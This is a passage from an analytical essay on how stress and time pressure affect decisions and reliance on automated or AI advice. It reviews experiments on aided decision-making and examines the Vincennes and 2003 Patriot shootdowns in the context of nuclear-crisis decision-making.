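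Some crises have no fixed cut-off, but every hour of delay does some harm, as when Soviet crews went on finishing their missiles while Kennedy deliberated. *When time is money*, a pair of experiments on choices of this kind, found that people mostly adapted well. But those who aimed for accuracy earned less than those who aimed to save effort, presumably because the extra care was worth less than the time it took.

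### Stress without a deadline

Keinan's 1987 experiment is useful here because it had no time limit. He had 101 undergraduates solve multiple-choice problems on a computer. According to Tohill and Holyoak (2000), the problems were analogies and the stress came from a threat of electric shock. One group could control the threat, a second could not, and a third worked without a threat.

The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. How they searched was related to whether they answered correctly. Being able to control the threat made no difference. The students chose early even though they had no time limit, so people can choose hastily without a deadline. A frightened leader given another ten minutes might therefore not use them to consider another option.

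Tohill and Holyoak object that a threat of shock during the task changes the task, because a student who is waiting for a shock may be distracted rather than anxious. They also criticise an earlier study that rushed people to make them anxious, since people who hurry make more mistakes whether or not they are anxious.

One way round both problems is to put people under stress before giving them the task. *The impact of semantic distance and induced stress on analogical reasoning* had some participants count backwards from 1,000 in steps of 13 and told them to go faster, while the others counted forwards from zero. The stressed participants were then worse at judging analogies between pairs of words, mainly because they accepted more false ones. Stress might have a similar effect in crises, where people often argue by analogy, as Robert Kennedy did when he compared the proposed air strike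 on Cuba to Pearl Harbor.

A University of Basel summary of experiments by Szymon Wichary, Jörg Rieskamp and a colleague also reports that stressed people limited their search for information, though it leaves open when this harms their decisions. Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall reviewed a wider set of studies, which put people under stress by having them hold a hand in ice water or give a speech. According to the Association for Psychological Science (2012), they found that stress helps people learn from good results but makes it harder to learn from bad ones. Mather adds that stressed people facing a hard decision may pay more attention to each option's advantages than to its drawbacks. A leader under stress might dwell on the missiles that an air strike would destroy and think too little about those it would miss.

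*The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of studies that used the threat of shock, notes that anxiety can also help people detect and avoid danger. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes people who find a situation demanding but believe they can cope from people who feel that it exceeds their resources. The two groups differ in how their hearts respond and in whether they want to approach the problem or withdraw from it. Two presidents could therefore respond differently to the stress of the same crisis.

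The threat of a shock probably produces fear, whereas an attack on one's country may mostly produce anger. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Daniel Post, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott cite earlier research which found that frightened people judge risks to be higher and avoid them, while angry people judge risks to be lower and take more of them. When they asked a military sample to imagine a serious escalation against the United States, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger and 29 percent high levels of fear. People often predict their feelings badly, but if these figures are even roughly right, experiments that frighten students may miss the emotion that matters most.

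### The belief that time is running out

In 1977, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed an account connecting stress with time in decisions where every option carries a serious risk. People who still hope for a better option and believe they have time to find one search carefully and weigh what they find. People who have the same hope but believe time is running out tend to panic. They search frantically, then seize on whatever promises immediate relief. Janis and Mann called this state hypervigilance. People who have lost hope of any good option tend to put off the decision or leave it to someone else.

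In this account, the damage comes from what people believe about the deadline, which may be wrong. An adviser who tells a prime minister she has ten minutes when she has two hours could push her into a panicked choice that the real deadline did not require. Holsti's finding that the leaders of 1914 wrote more and more about time would then matter even where they misjudged how much time they had.

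Tests have supported the theory less than its popularity suggests. In Janis and Mann's model, people process information most carefully under moderate stress and less carefully under low or high stress. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, used questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. Of four measures of careful processing, only the number of alternatives considered showed the predicted pattern, and only weakly. Executives resemble heads of government more than undergraduates do, but few are likely to have been close to panic when deciding about a plant. The result is therefore evidence against the model for ordinary business decisions, but has little bearing on how leaders would respond to a missile warning.

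### Commanders who recognise what to do

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, would dispute the assumption behind much of this work that a good decision-maker compares alternatives. He and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, trace his approach, now known as naturalistic decision making, to models that researchers developed in the mid-1980s from decisions in the field.

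Suppose a commander arrives at a burning block of flats and sees smoke coming from the roof and the basement but not from the floors between. She recognises a fire climbing inside the walls, so she knows what to watch for and which action usually works. She imagines her crew carrying it out. If she foresees no serious problem, she gives the order. Otherwise, she adjusts the plan or moves on to the next one that occurs to her. She considers one option at a time and stops at the first she expects to work, a process Klein called recognition-primed decision making.

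The fire commander's case is a strong objection to the laboratory studies. Keinan treats answering before looking at every alternative as a failure, but a fire commander who does this is using a skill that saves lives, because the fire grows while she thinks. Students choosing among unfamiliar gambles have no experience to draw on, so experiments on them cannot show the value of experience.

In Payne and colleagues' simulation, taking the first option that was good enough was the least accurate of the five rules in the table, even without a time limit. But the simulated options came in random order, whereas an expert's memory brings up the good ones first. An expert who stops at the first workable option therefore does well only if experience has made her first ideas good, and Klein's argument depends on this condition. In October 1962, nearly everyone in the room first thought of the air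 strike that Kennedy later rejected.

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that such intuition requires two conditions. The situations must be regular enough for reliable signs to exist, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs from practice and feedback. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) gives the example of weather forecasters, who predict rain well over short periods because they forecast often and soon find out whether they were right. They have more trouble with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rarer.

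Nuclear crises are far rarer than hurricanes, and McDermott notes that they provide very few cases to learn from. Even a leader who has been through one gets poor feedback, because a peaceful outcome can result from either good judgement or luck. Some leaders also surround themselves with loyalists who will not tell them they were wrong.

Heads of government have long experience of bargaining, which may help them judge whether an opponent is bluffing or needs a way to save face, but does not help them judge a radar track. McDermott also warns that leaders who rose to power by trusting their instincts may go on trusting them where they have no relevant experience. She recommends that they practise good decision procedures before a crisis, which fits the gains that Payne's students made in a single session. Rehearsal could teach a president to ask what the other options are, but it is less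 likely to teach him how a real adversary will respond, because the designers of an exercise have to make up the response.

Experience does not always protect professionals from the effects of stress. In March 1989 an Air Ontario airliner with snow and ice on its wings crashed on take-off from Dryden, Ontario, killing 24 people. A study that the National Academies describe concluded that time pressure and other stressors had quite likely led the pilots to make poor decisions about de-icing and departure. However, investigators who start from a crash can easily attribute it to stress, because they do not study the hurried crews who landed safely.

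### From students to heads of government

The students in these experiments could win a few dollars or were threatened with a shock, and they worked on problems with known answers. In a crisis, nobody knows the true odds that an adversary will back down. A leader with little time will probably also look at fewer things, since even a leader can't read twenty documents in a minute. But these studies are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in leaders. Higher stakes could make a leader concentrate harder than a student does, or frighten her more, and no experiment can ethically raise the stakes far enough to find out.

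Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that presidents and military leaders are subject to the same psychological mechanisms as the public, and that expertise does not make them immune. The effects plausibly exist in leaders too, but this does not mean they are equally strong. Klein's work on commanders gives good reason to expect differences wherever experience is relevant.

Leaders also have staffs, while the students worked alone. An adviser may notice an option that a hurried president has skipped. But advisers work to the same deadline, and groups have weaknesses of their own. *Decision Making in Action*, a collection co-edited by Klein (1993), has a separate chapter on these weaknesses. A leader can also exclude an adviser who disagrees, even without a ten-minute deadline. McDermott writes that Jimmy Carter, while planning the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, grew frustrated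 with the objections of his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and held the decisive meetings when he knew that Vance could not attend.

The experiments support the claim that people with less time check less, and Keinan's results suggest that frightened people may check less even when they have time. The experiments cannot show that people then adopt a recommendation as their decision, because the students received no recommendations.

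## Experiments on automated advice under time limits

Several groups of researchers have given people a decision aid that was deliberately wrong on some problems, and then cut the time to answer. In many of these experiments, hurried people followed the aid more often, including when it was wrong, though usually by a modest margin. This is what we would expect if short deadlines lead people to adopt recommendations as their decisions.

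### Searching for targets with an aid

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission while an aid told them whether a target was there. They varied the aid's reliability and the time people had. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

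People can do better with less time when they have a highly reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) explains this with another experiment by Rice and Keller. When operators had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and matched or beat its performance. The 2013 experiment found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could see those for themselves and had less to gain from the aid.

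People can also keep following an aid's advice out of habit after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions, each either fast or slow, with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Those whose first session was fast kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid, and they did just as well. The habit was useful with such an accurate aid, but the students never had to use a less accurate one. A staff that rehearses at speed with a reliable system might carry the same habit into a slower crisis where the system's advice is poor.

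Results were less encouraging in two luggage-screening experiments. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and less time hurt performance whether or not people had an aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and less time hurt only the people working alone. Less time never improved performance, and people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

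Later papers describe these two experiments in nearly opposite ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a case of people relying less on an aid when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) says that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, and that time pressure hurt their performance with or without an aid. The original abstract reports how well people performed and mentions neither a rise nor a fall in reliance. Time pressure hurt performance both with and without an aid only when the advice came first.

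The performance results could support either reading. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure lowered unaided performance while aided performance held up, so people were probably relying on the aid for more of their decisions. But when the advice came first, even people with the highly reliable aid did worse under time pressure, which is hard to explain if they had simply begun to follow it.

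A later experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag's image people checked. The 45 novices had 5 or 10 seconds per bag to look for weapons and could see only the part of the image under a small window that they moved with the mouse. In half the trials, they had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. Those with 5 seconds detected weapons less well and, when a bag held no weapon, uncovered less of the image before answering. The aid lowered performance overall, which the researchers attributed to its moderate reliability. The shorter time limit alone could explain why people checked less, so the result does not show that they used the aid as a substitute for looking.

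### Advice before or after a first judgement

The order of advice and judgement mattered in the luggage experiments, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested it more directly. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so anyone could work out the answer from the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, each with a short reason that participants could check.

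Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A timer counted down from 60 seconds and turned red at zero, but people could keep working after that.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without the timer. Those who saw the advice first followed poor advice, meaning wrong or merely acceptable recommendations, 51 percent of the time without the timer and 56 percent with it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had once worked against the timer stayed fast after it was gone, much as the students in the drone task had done, and this blurred the comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people worked either with the timer throughout or without it:

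| | Poor advice followed, no timer → timer | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Advice shown after an answer | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| No advice | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |

This time, the timer clearly made people follow more poor advice when they saw it first (p = 0.008). The increase was large, at 18 percentage points, but hurried people still rejected about two in five of the poor recommendations. Their accuracy also fell very little, whereas it fell a great deal for people without an AI. On this task, hurried people did much better with a mediocre AI adviser than with none.

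The figures for poor advice count every final answer that matched the AI's. When people see the advice first, we can't tell whether they would have made the same mistake alone. Some of the poor advice was also good enough to cure the alien, and accepting an adequate answer under time pressure is not the same as obeying blindly.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice. With the timer running, it reduced how often people followed poor advice from 59 to 44 percent, but added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third more time. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, probably because people who had already given an answer also made less use of good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort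 into their own answer.

Making a judgement before seeing automated advice only partly protects people from the advice's errors. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After a first answer, participants saw the decision of a simulated facial-recognition system and answered again. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. The system's decisions improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces only briefly, but they still did worse than the system alone. Its wrong decisions made their answers worse at every time limit.

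A bigger improvement under time pressure does not prove greater reliance, despite the paper's title. Suppose the system is always right and people switch to its answer half the time when they disagree with it. If they are right about 80 of 100 pairs of faces on their own, they disagree with it 20 times and gain 10 right answers. If a short look at the faces lowers their own score to 60, they disagree 40 times and gain 20 right answers, twice as many, although they are no more willing to switch.

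Each participant also saw only two wrong decisions at each time limit, so the experiment provides very little evidence about over-reliance. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, using faces that people found easier to match, showed the same pattern but no statistically significant effect.

People also differ in how much they rely on advice, which averages hide. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, and those who followed more poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, making the more reliant people answer before seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. The less reliant people did about as well with the advice shown first, and were faster. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted which half someone would be in. A country in a crisis has one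 leader, who may be far from average, and a rehearsal would probably reveal more about that leader's habits than a psychological profile.

Without a timer, people who received the AI's recommendation on only some of the puzzles followed poor advice more often than people who received it on every puzzle. Other researchers had already found this and called it a scarcity effect. The effect disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because the timer had already raised reliance. A head of government would very rarely see an AI's recommendation in a nuclear crisis, so experiments that show advice on every trial may understate how much she would rely on it when she has time to think.

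### How far experts move towards the advice

Many judgements are estimates, such as how many of an adversary's missiles are ready to fire, and people can then accept part of the advice. Researchers measure how much with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first thinks 40 missiles are ready, hears an AI's estimate of 80 and settles on 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and it is undefined if her first estimate matched the AI's.

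Rosbach and colleagues give benchmarks for how far people move their estimates toward advice. Moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. They seem to move further when the advice comes from an algorithm, with an average of about 45 percent in one group of experiments and 54 percent among general practitioners who received an AI's assessment of cancer risk.

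Their own experiment is valuable because the participants were experts doing a familiar task. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The predictions came from a real AI and were very accurate for about half of the images but badly wrong for many of the others.

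The researchers' variant of the weight of advice, which always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In the missile example, that increase would raise the officer's final estimate from about 59 to about 62.

The researchers also counted the cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong with incorrect AI advice. Being right meant placing the image on the correct side of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points rather than 19.4. But with 19 cases on each side and a wide spread among them, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it for significance.

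The 7 percent rate may overstate the harm. Nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two judgements made two weeks apart. The variant is also flawed, as the researchers acknowledge, because it ignores the direction of a change. An expert who moves from 40 to 35 when the AI advises 80 scores 0.10 rather than a negative number. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which alone could raise the score. In a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the AI's influence was still 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, so inconsistency probably does not explain the whole rise.

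The experts reported their experience in four bands: under 5 years of practice, 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15. Each step up was associated with a reliance score 0.06 lower, the same amount that the countdown added. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident after seeing its prediction relied on it more. A leader's confidence after a briefing is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

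Time pressure may have the advantage of making people less inclined to favour AI advice that confirms their own judgment. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) gave 28 experts the same task and found that they followed the AI more closely when it agreed with a mistaken first estimate. The time limit increased their overall reliance on the AI but weakened this preference for agreement. If the same holds in a crisis, a leader short of time would give more weight to an AI that contradicts her preferred plan than a leader with more time would.

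### Results that do not fit

Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, had people answer a problem before seeing the AI's advice, and shortened either the time to study the problem or the time to reconsider after the advice. Having less time to study did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and they usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider.

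One possible explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, whether it is their own or the AI's. That would explain why the time limit had a much larger effect in the alien puzzles when the advice came first. It also fits the pathologists' results, since they saw the AI's prediction from the start of the second round. It fits the luggage experiments less well. If the explanation is right, what a leader hears first matters more in a short crisis than in a long one.

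Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that a time limit made some workers worse at telling good AI advice from bad, rather than simply more reliant on it. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. After giving a first answer, the workers saw an AI's verdict, which was right for only half of the chosen reviews. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Among workers who also saw a written explanation from ChatGPT, the limit reduced both the share of right advice they took and the share of wrong advice they resisted. The explanations could not have helped them much in judging the advice, because ChatGPT could write one for either verdict.

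The workers also hurried more than they had to. Without a limit they spent about 30 seconds on each review, so the limit should have barely affected most of them, but they cut their time to about 20 seconds. This fits Janis and Mann's account, in which the belief that time is running out impairs decisions. One worker wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." This almost exactly fits the definition of automatic adoption, but it is one person's comment about judging hotel reviews for a few dollars.

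Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone pilots who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. The participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, in 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong, and in 60 percent of those where it would put civilians or infrastructure at risk but also offer a military gain. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates.

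This is weak evidence that haste left reliance unchanged. If the AI recommended attack about as often as restraint, officers could have followed its advice much more often when rushed without changing the total number of attacks. Officers did report feeling slightly less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 to 69 when they had the AI and from 73 to 71 when they had less time. Nothing in the attack rates suggests that these changes affected what officers did.

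Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and could accept or reject an aid's proposal. Participants caught fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In a simulation of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when time was short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. People who use automation more may still judge its answers as carefully as before.

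Taken at face value, these results show that hurried participants were far from adopting AI advice automatically. Pathologists still gave their own estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, and puzzle-solvers rejected many of its poor recommendations. But both groups could check the advice against an image or a set of rules in front of them, and leaders in a crisis face few questions they can check this way.

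### Why haste helps with one aid and harms with another

The drone experiments, where hurry helped with a good aid and hurt with a bad one, are easier to understand with a little arithmetic. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability r. Its user rejects right advice with probability f and wrong advice with probability d. Rejecting wrong advice on such a question produces the right answer, so

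team accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)d

Now suppose that a time limit makes the user more compliant. She used to reject 10 percent of right advice and now rejects 2 percent. She used to catch half of the wrong advice and now catches a tenth of it. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Aid's reliability | Team accuracy with time to check | Team accuracy in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.936 |
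| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.628 |

The user behaves the same way in every row. She gains accuracy with the best aid because most of the advice she used to reject was right, and loses accuracy with the worst because she now accepts many errors she would have caught. The gain and loss cancel when the aid is right about 83 percent of the time. If she has also become worse at telling right advice from wrong, as the workers judging hotel reviews did, she rejects more right advice and accepts more wrong advice, so she loses accuracy however reliable the aid is.

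The formula also shows why people with a good aid so often do worse than the aid alone. When the aid is right 95 percent of the time, the unhurried user corrects its mistakes in 2.5 cases out of 100 but replaces its right advice with a wrong answer in 9.5. She could do better than the aid only by rejecting right advice much less often, or by having some way to recognise its mistakes.

Whether a compliant leader does better than a sceptical one depends on how reliable the aid is, and nobody knows how reliable it would be in a crisis between nuclear powers. Even a good overall record would not be enough to judge by, because an aid's warnings can be less reliable than its all-clears. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, half of the bags held a weapon, and in every 60 bags the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. It was right 85 percent of the time overall, but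 only 78 percent of its warnings were right, compared with 96 percent of its all-clears.

If only one bag in a thousand held a weapon, which might be closer to the real rate at an airport, about one in 280 of the same aid's warnings would be correct. Real nuclear attacks have made up an even smaller share of early-warning alerts. An aid could therefore correctly report no attack for decades and still deserve little trust when it reports one. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a user who became more accurate by complying could still end up worse off if her few remaining errors were mistaken strikes.

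## Air-defence crews: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air-defence crews work in conditions much like those of the experiments, but their mistakes can kill people. A system tracks objects in the sky, and the crew has minutes or less to decide whether to fire at one. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In the spring of 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from their system, while the cruiser's crew acted on beliefs that their system's data contradicted.

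### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, computers and missile control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances here are in nautical miles:

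| Local time | Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | Reported an F-14 fighter |
| 10:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Got permission to fire at 20 miles if warnings failed |
| 10:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:53 | 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | Began reporting a descent |
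| 10:54:00 | 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Captain turned the firing key five seconds later |
| 10:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

All 290 people on board died, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*.

The first label came from a standing instruction to treat every aircraft leaving Iran as an assumed enemy. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then queried its transponder, which answers an automatic "friend or foe" radio signal with a code, and saw a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s.

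The code almost certainly came from a different aircraft. His device read replies only from a chosen area. He had pointed it at the airport and left it there for nearly 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the runway, which that day's weather carried unusually far. Aegis recorded only the code the control tower had assigned to the airliner.

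The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed information to the ship's commanders, queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only the ordinary code. He was still convinced that it was a fighter. When it was about 15 miles away, he began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Three others remembered a descent, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

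### How the crew came to see an attack

The testimony differed so sharply from the tapes that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". In this distortion, called scenario fulfilment, the coordinator became sure that he was watching an attack and then made the evidence fit. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so they were interpreting testimony that others had collected.

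Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his screen. An approaching aircraft's distance keeps falling, so either mistake would sound like a descent.

Another possible source of confusion was the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number a nearby frigate had given it. A British ship soon used 4474 for a friendly military jet more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes briefly called up that jet's track, which showed a speed of 448 knots, and the crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots when it was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but someone could still have looked up the old number.

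The crew's memories are poor evidence of what they saw before firing. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet. Aegis recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling.

Captain Rogers relied on the officer next to him for the aircraft's altitude. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show it, and he was directing a gun battle in which one of his two guns had jammed and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. The officer could have seen the true altitude by glancing at his own console. He later told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

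Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The crew therefore did not over-rely on Aegis, but they did put too much trust in one stray transponder reading, which a badly designed device had made easy to assign to the wrong aircraft. After that they mostly trusted one another. A head of government would also hear a machine's output mainly through other people, who could report it wrongly even when the machine was right.

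The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it was no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was going to pass it rather than fly directly towards it.

Senior officers in the US Department of Defense disagreed about how much the mistaken reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, arguing that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 report, since nothing had proved it harmless.

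The Vincennes crew tried to identify the aircraft by radio, broadcasting repeated warnings, and took the silence as a bad sign. An answer would probably have saved the airliner. But its pilots were busy with the climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The silence was therefore much weaker evidence than the captain thought.

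The American military reached these judgements by investigating itself. Investigators found no one on board culpable, and the chairman held Iran mainly responsible. Fogarty also found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle. The second-by-second data are more reliable than the verdicts on blame, because another ship's crew and separate intelligence sources confirmed the airliner's climb or its code.

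### The Tornado and the Hornet

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals, and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

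The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered the transponder signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began to descend towards its base. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

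The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The system queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They did check the computer's classification, since a reply would have stopped them from firing. But the computer had already used the missing reply to make that classification, so one broken transponder both contributed to it and seemed to confirm it.

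The Patriot crew had limited means of checking independently whether the Tornado was friendly. The battery's equipment could query two kinds of transponder code, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler kind, which all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

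Accounts differ on how much time the crew had and how well trained it was. FlightGlobal says the crew had less than a minute to decide and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between classification and destruction. Both could be right if the classification had been on the screen for a while before the crew had to decide. FlightGlobal also calls the operators newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained but notes that their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. The training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

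Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. If all three were looking at similar radar data, their agreement added little evidence that the target was a missile.

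Much less is publicly known about the Navy jet's shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the soldiers had broken launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain how they had done so or why they had misidentified the jet. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats. This suggests, but does not prove, that the operators accepted a machine's error, as the Tornado's attackers did.

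The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, which likely contributed to the shootdowns, and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The RAF inquiry also blamed autonomous operation, but used the term to mean that the battery was working without full contact with headquarters. Its wording makes clear that the crew, not the computer, launched the missile at the Tornado.

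The Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. The battery that shot down the Tornado had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, so its crew had recent evidence that they could trust the system. But success against ballistic missiles was little evidence of how well it could tell an anti-radiation missile from a descending jet.

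### What more time would have changed

In the Tornado's case, more time would probably have prevented the accident. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew would only have had to wait, without investigating anything or doubting the computer.

The Vincennes is a less clear case of short decision time. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for about three minutes and forty seconds of that, and General Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. But several consoles showed the true altitude throughout, and reading it would have taken a second or two. The gunboats took up most of the captain's attention, which limited him more than the lack of time did.

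He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited more than a minute longer, partly because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. During that wait, he received false reports that the aircraft was descending. With another minute, someone might have corrected them, but the coordinator had already dismissed one contrary reading.

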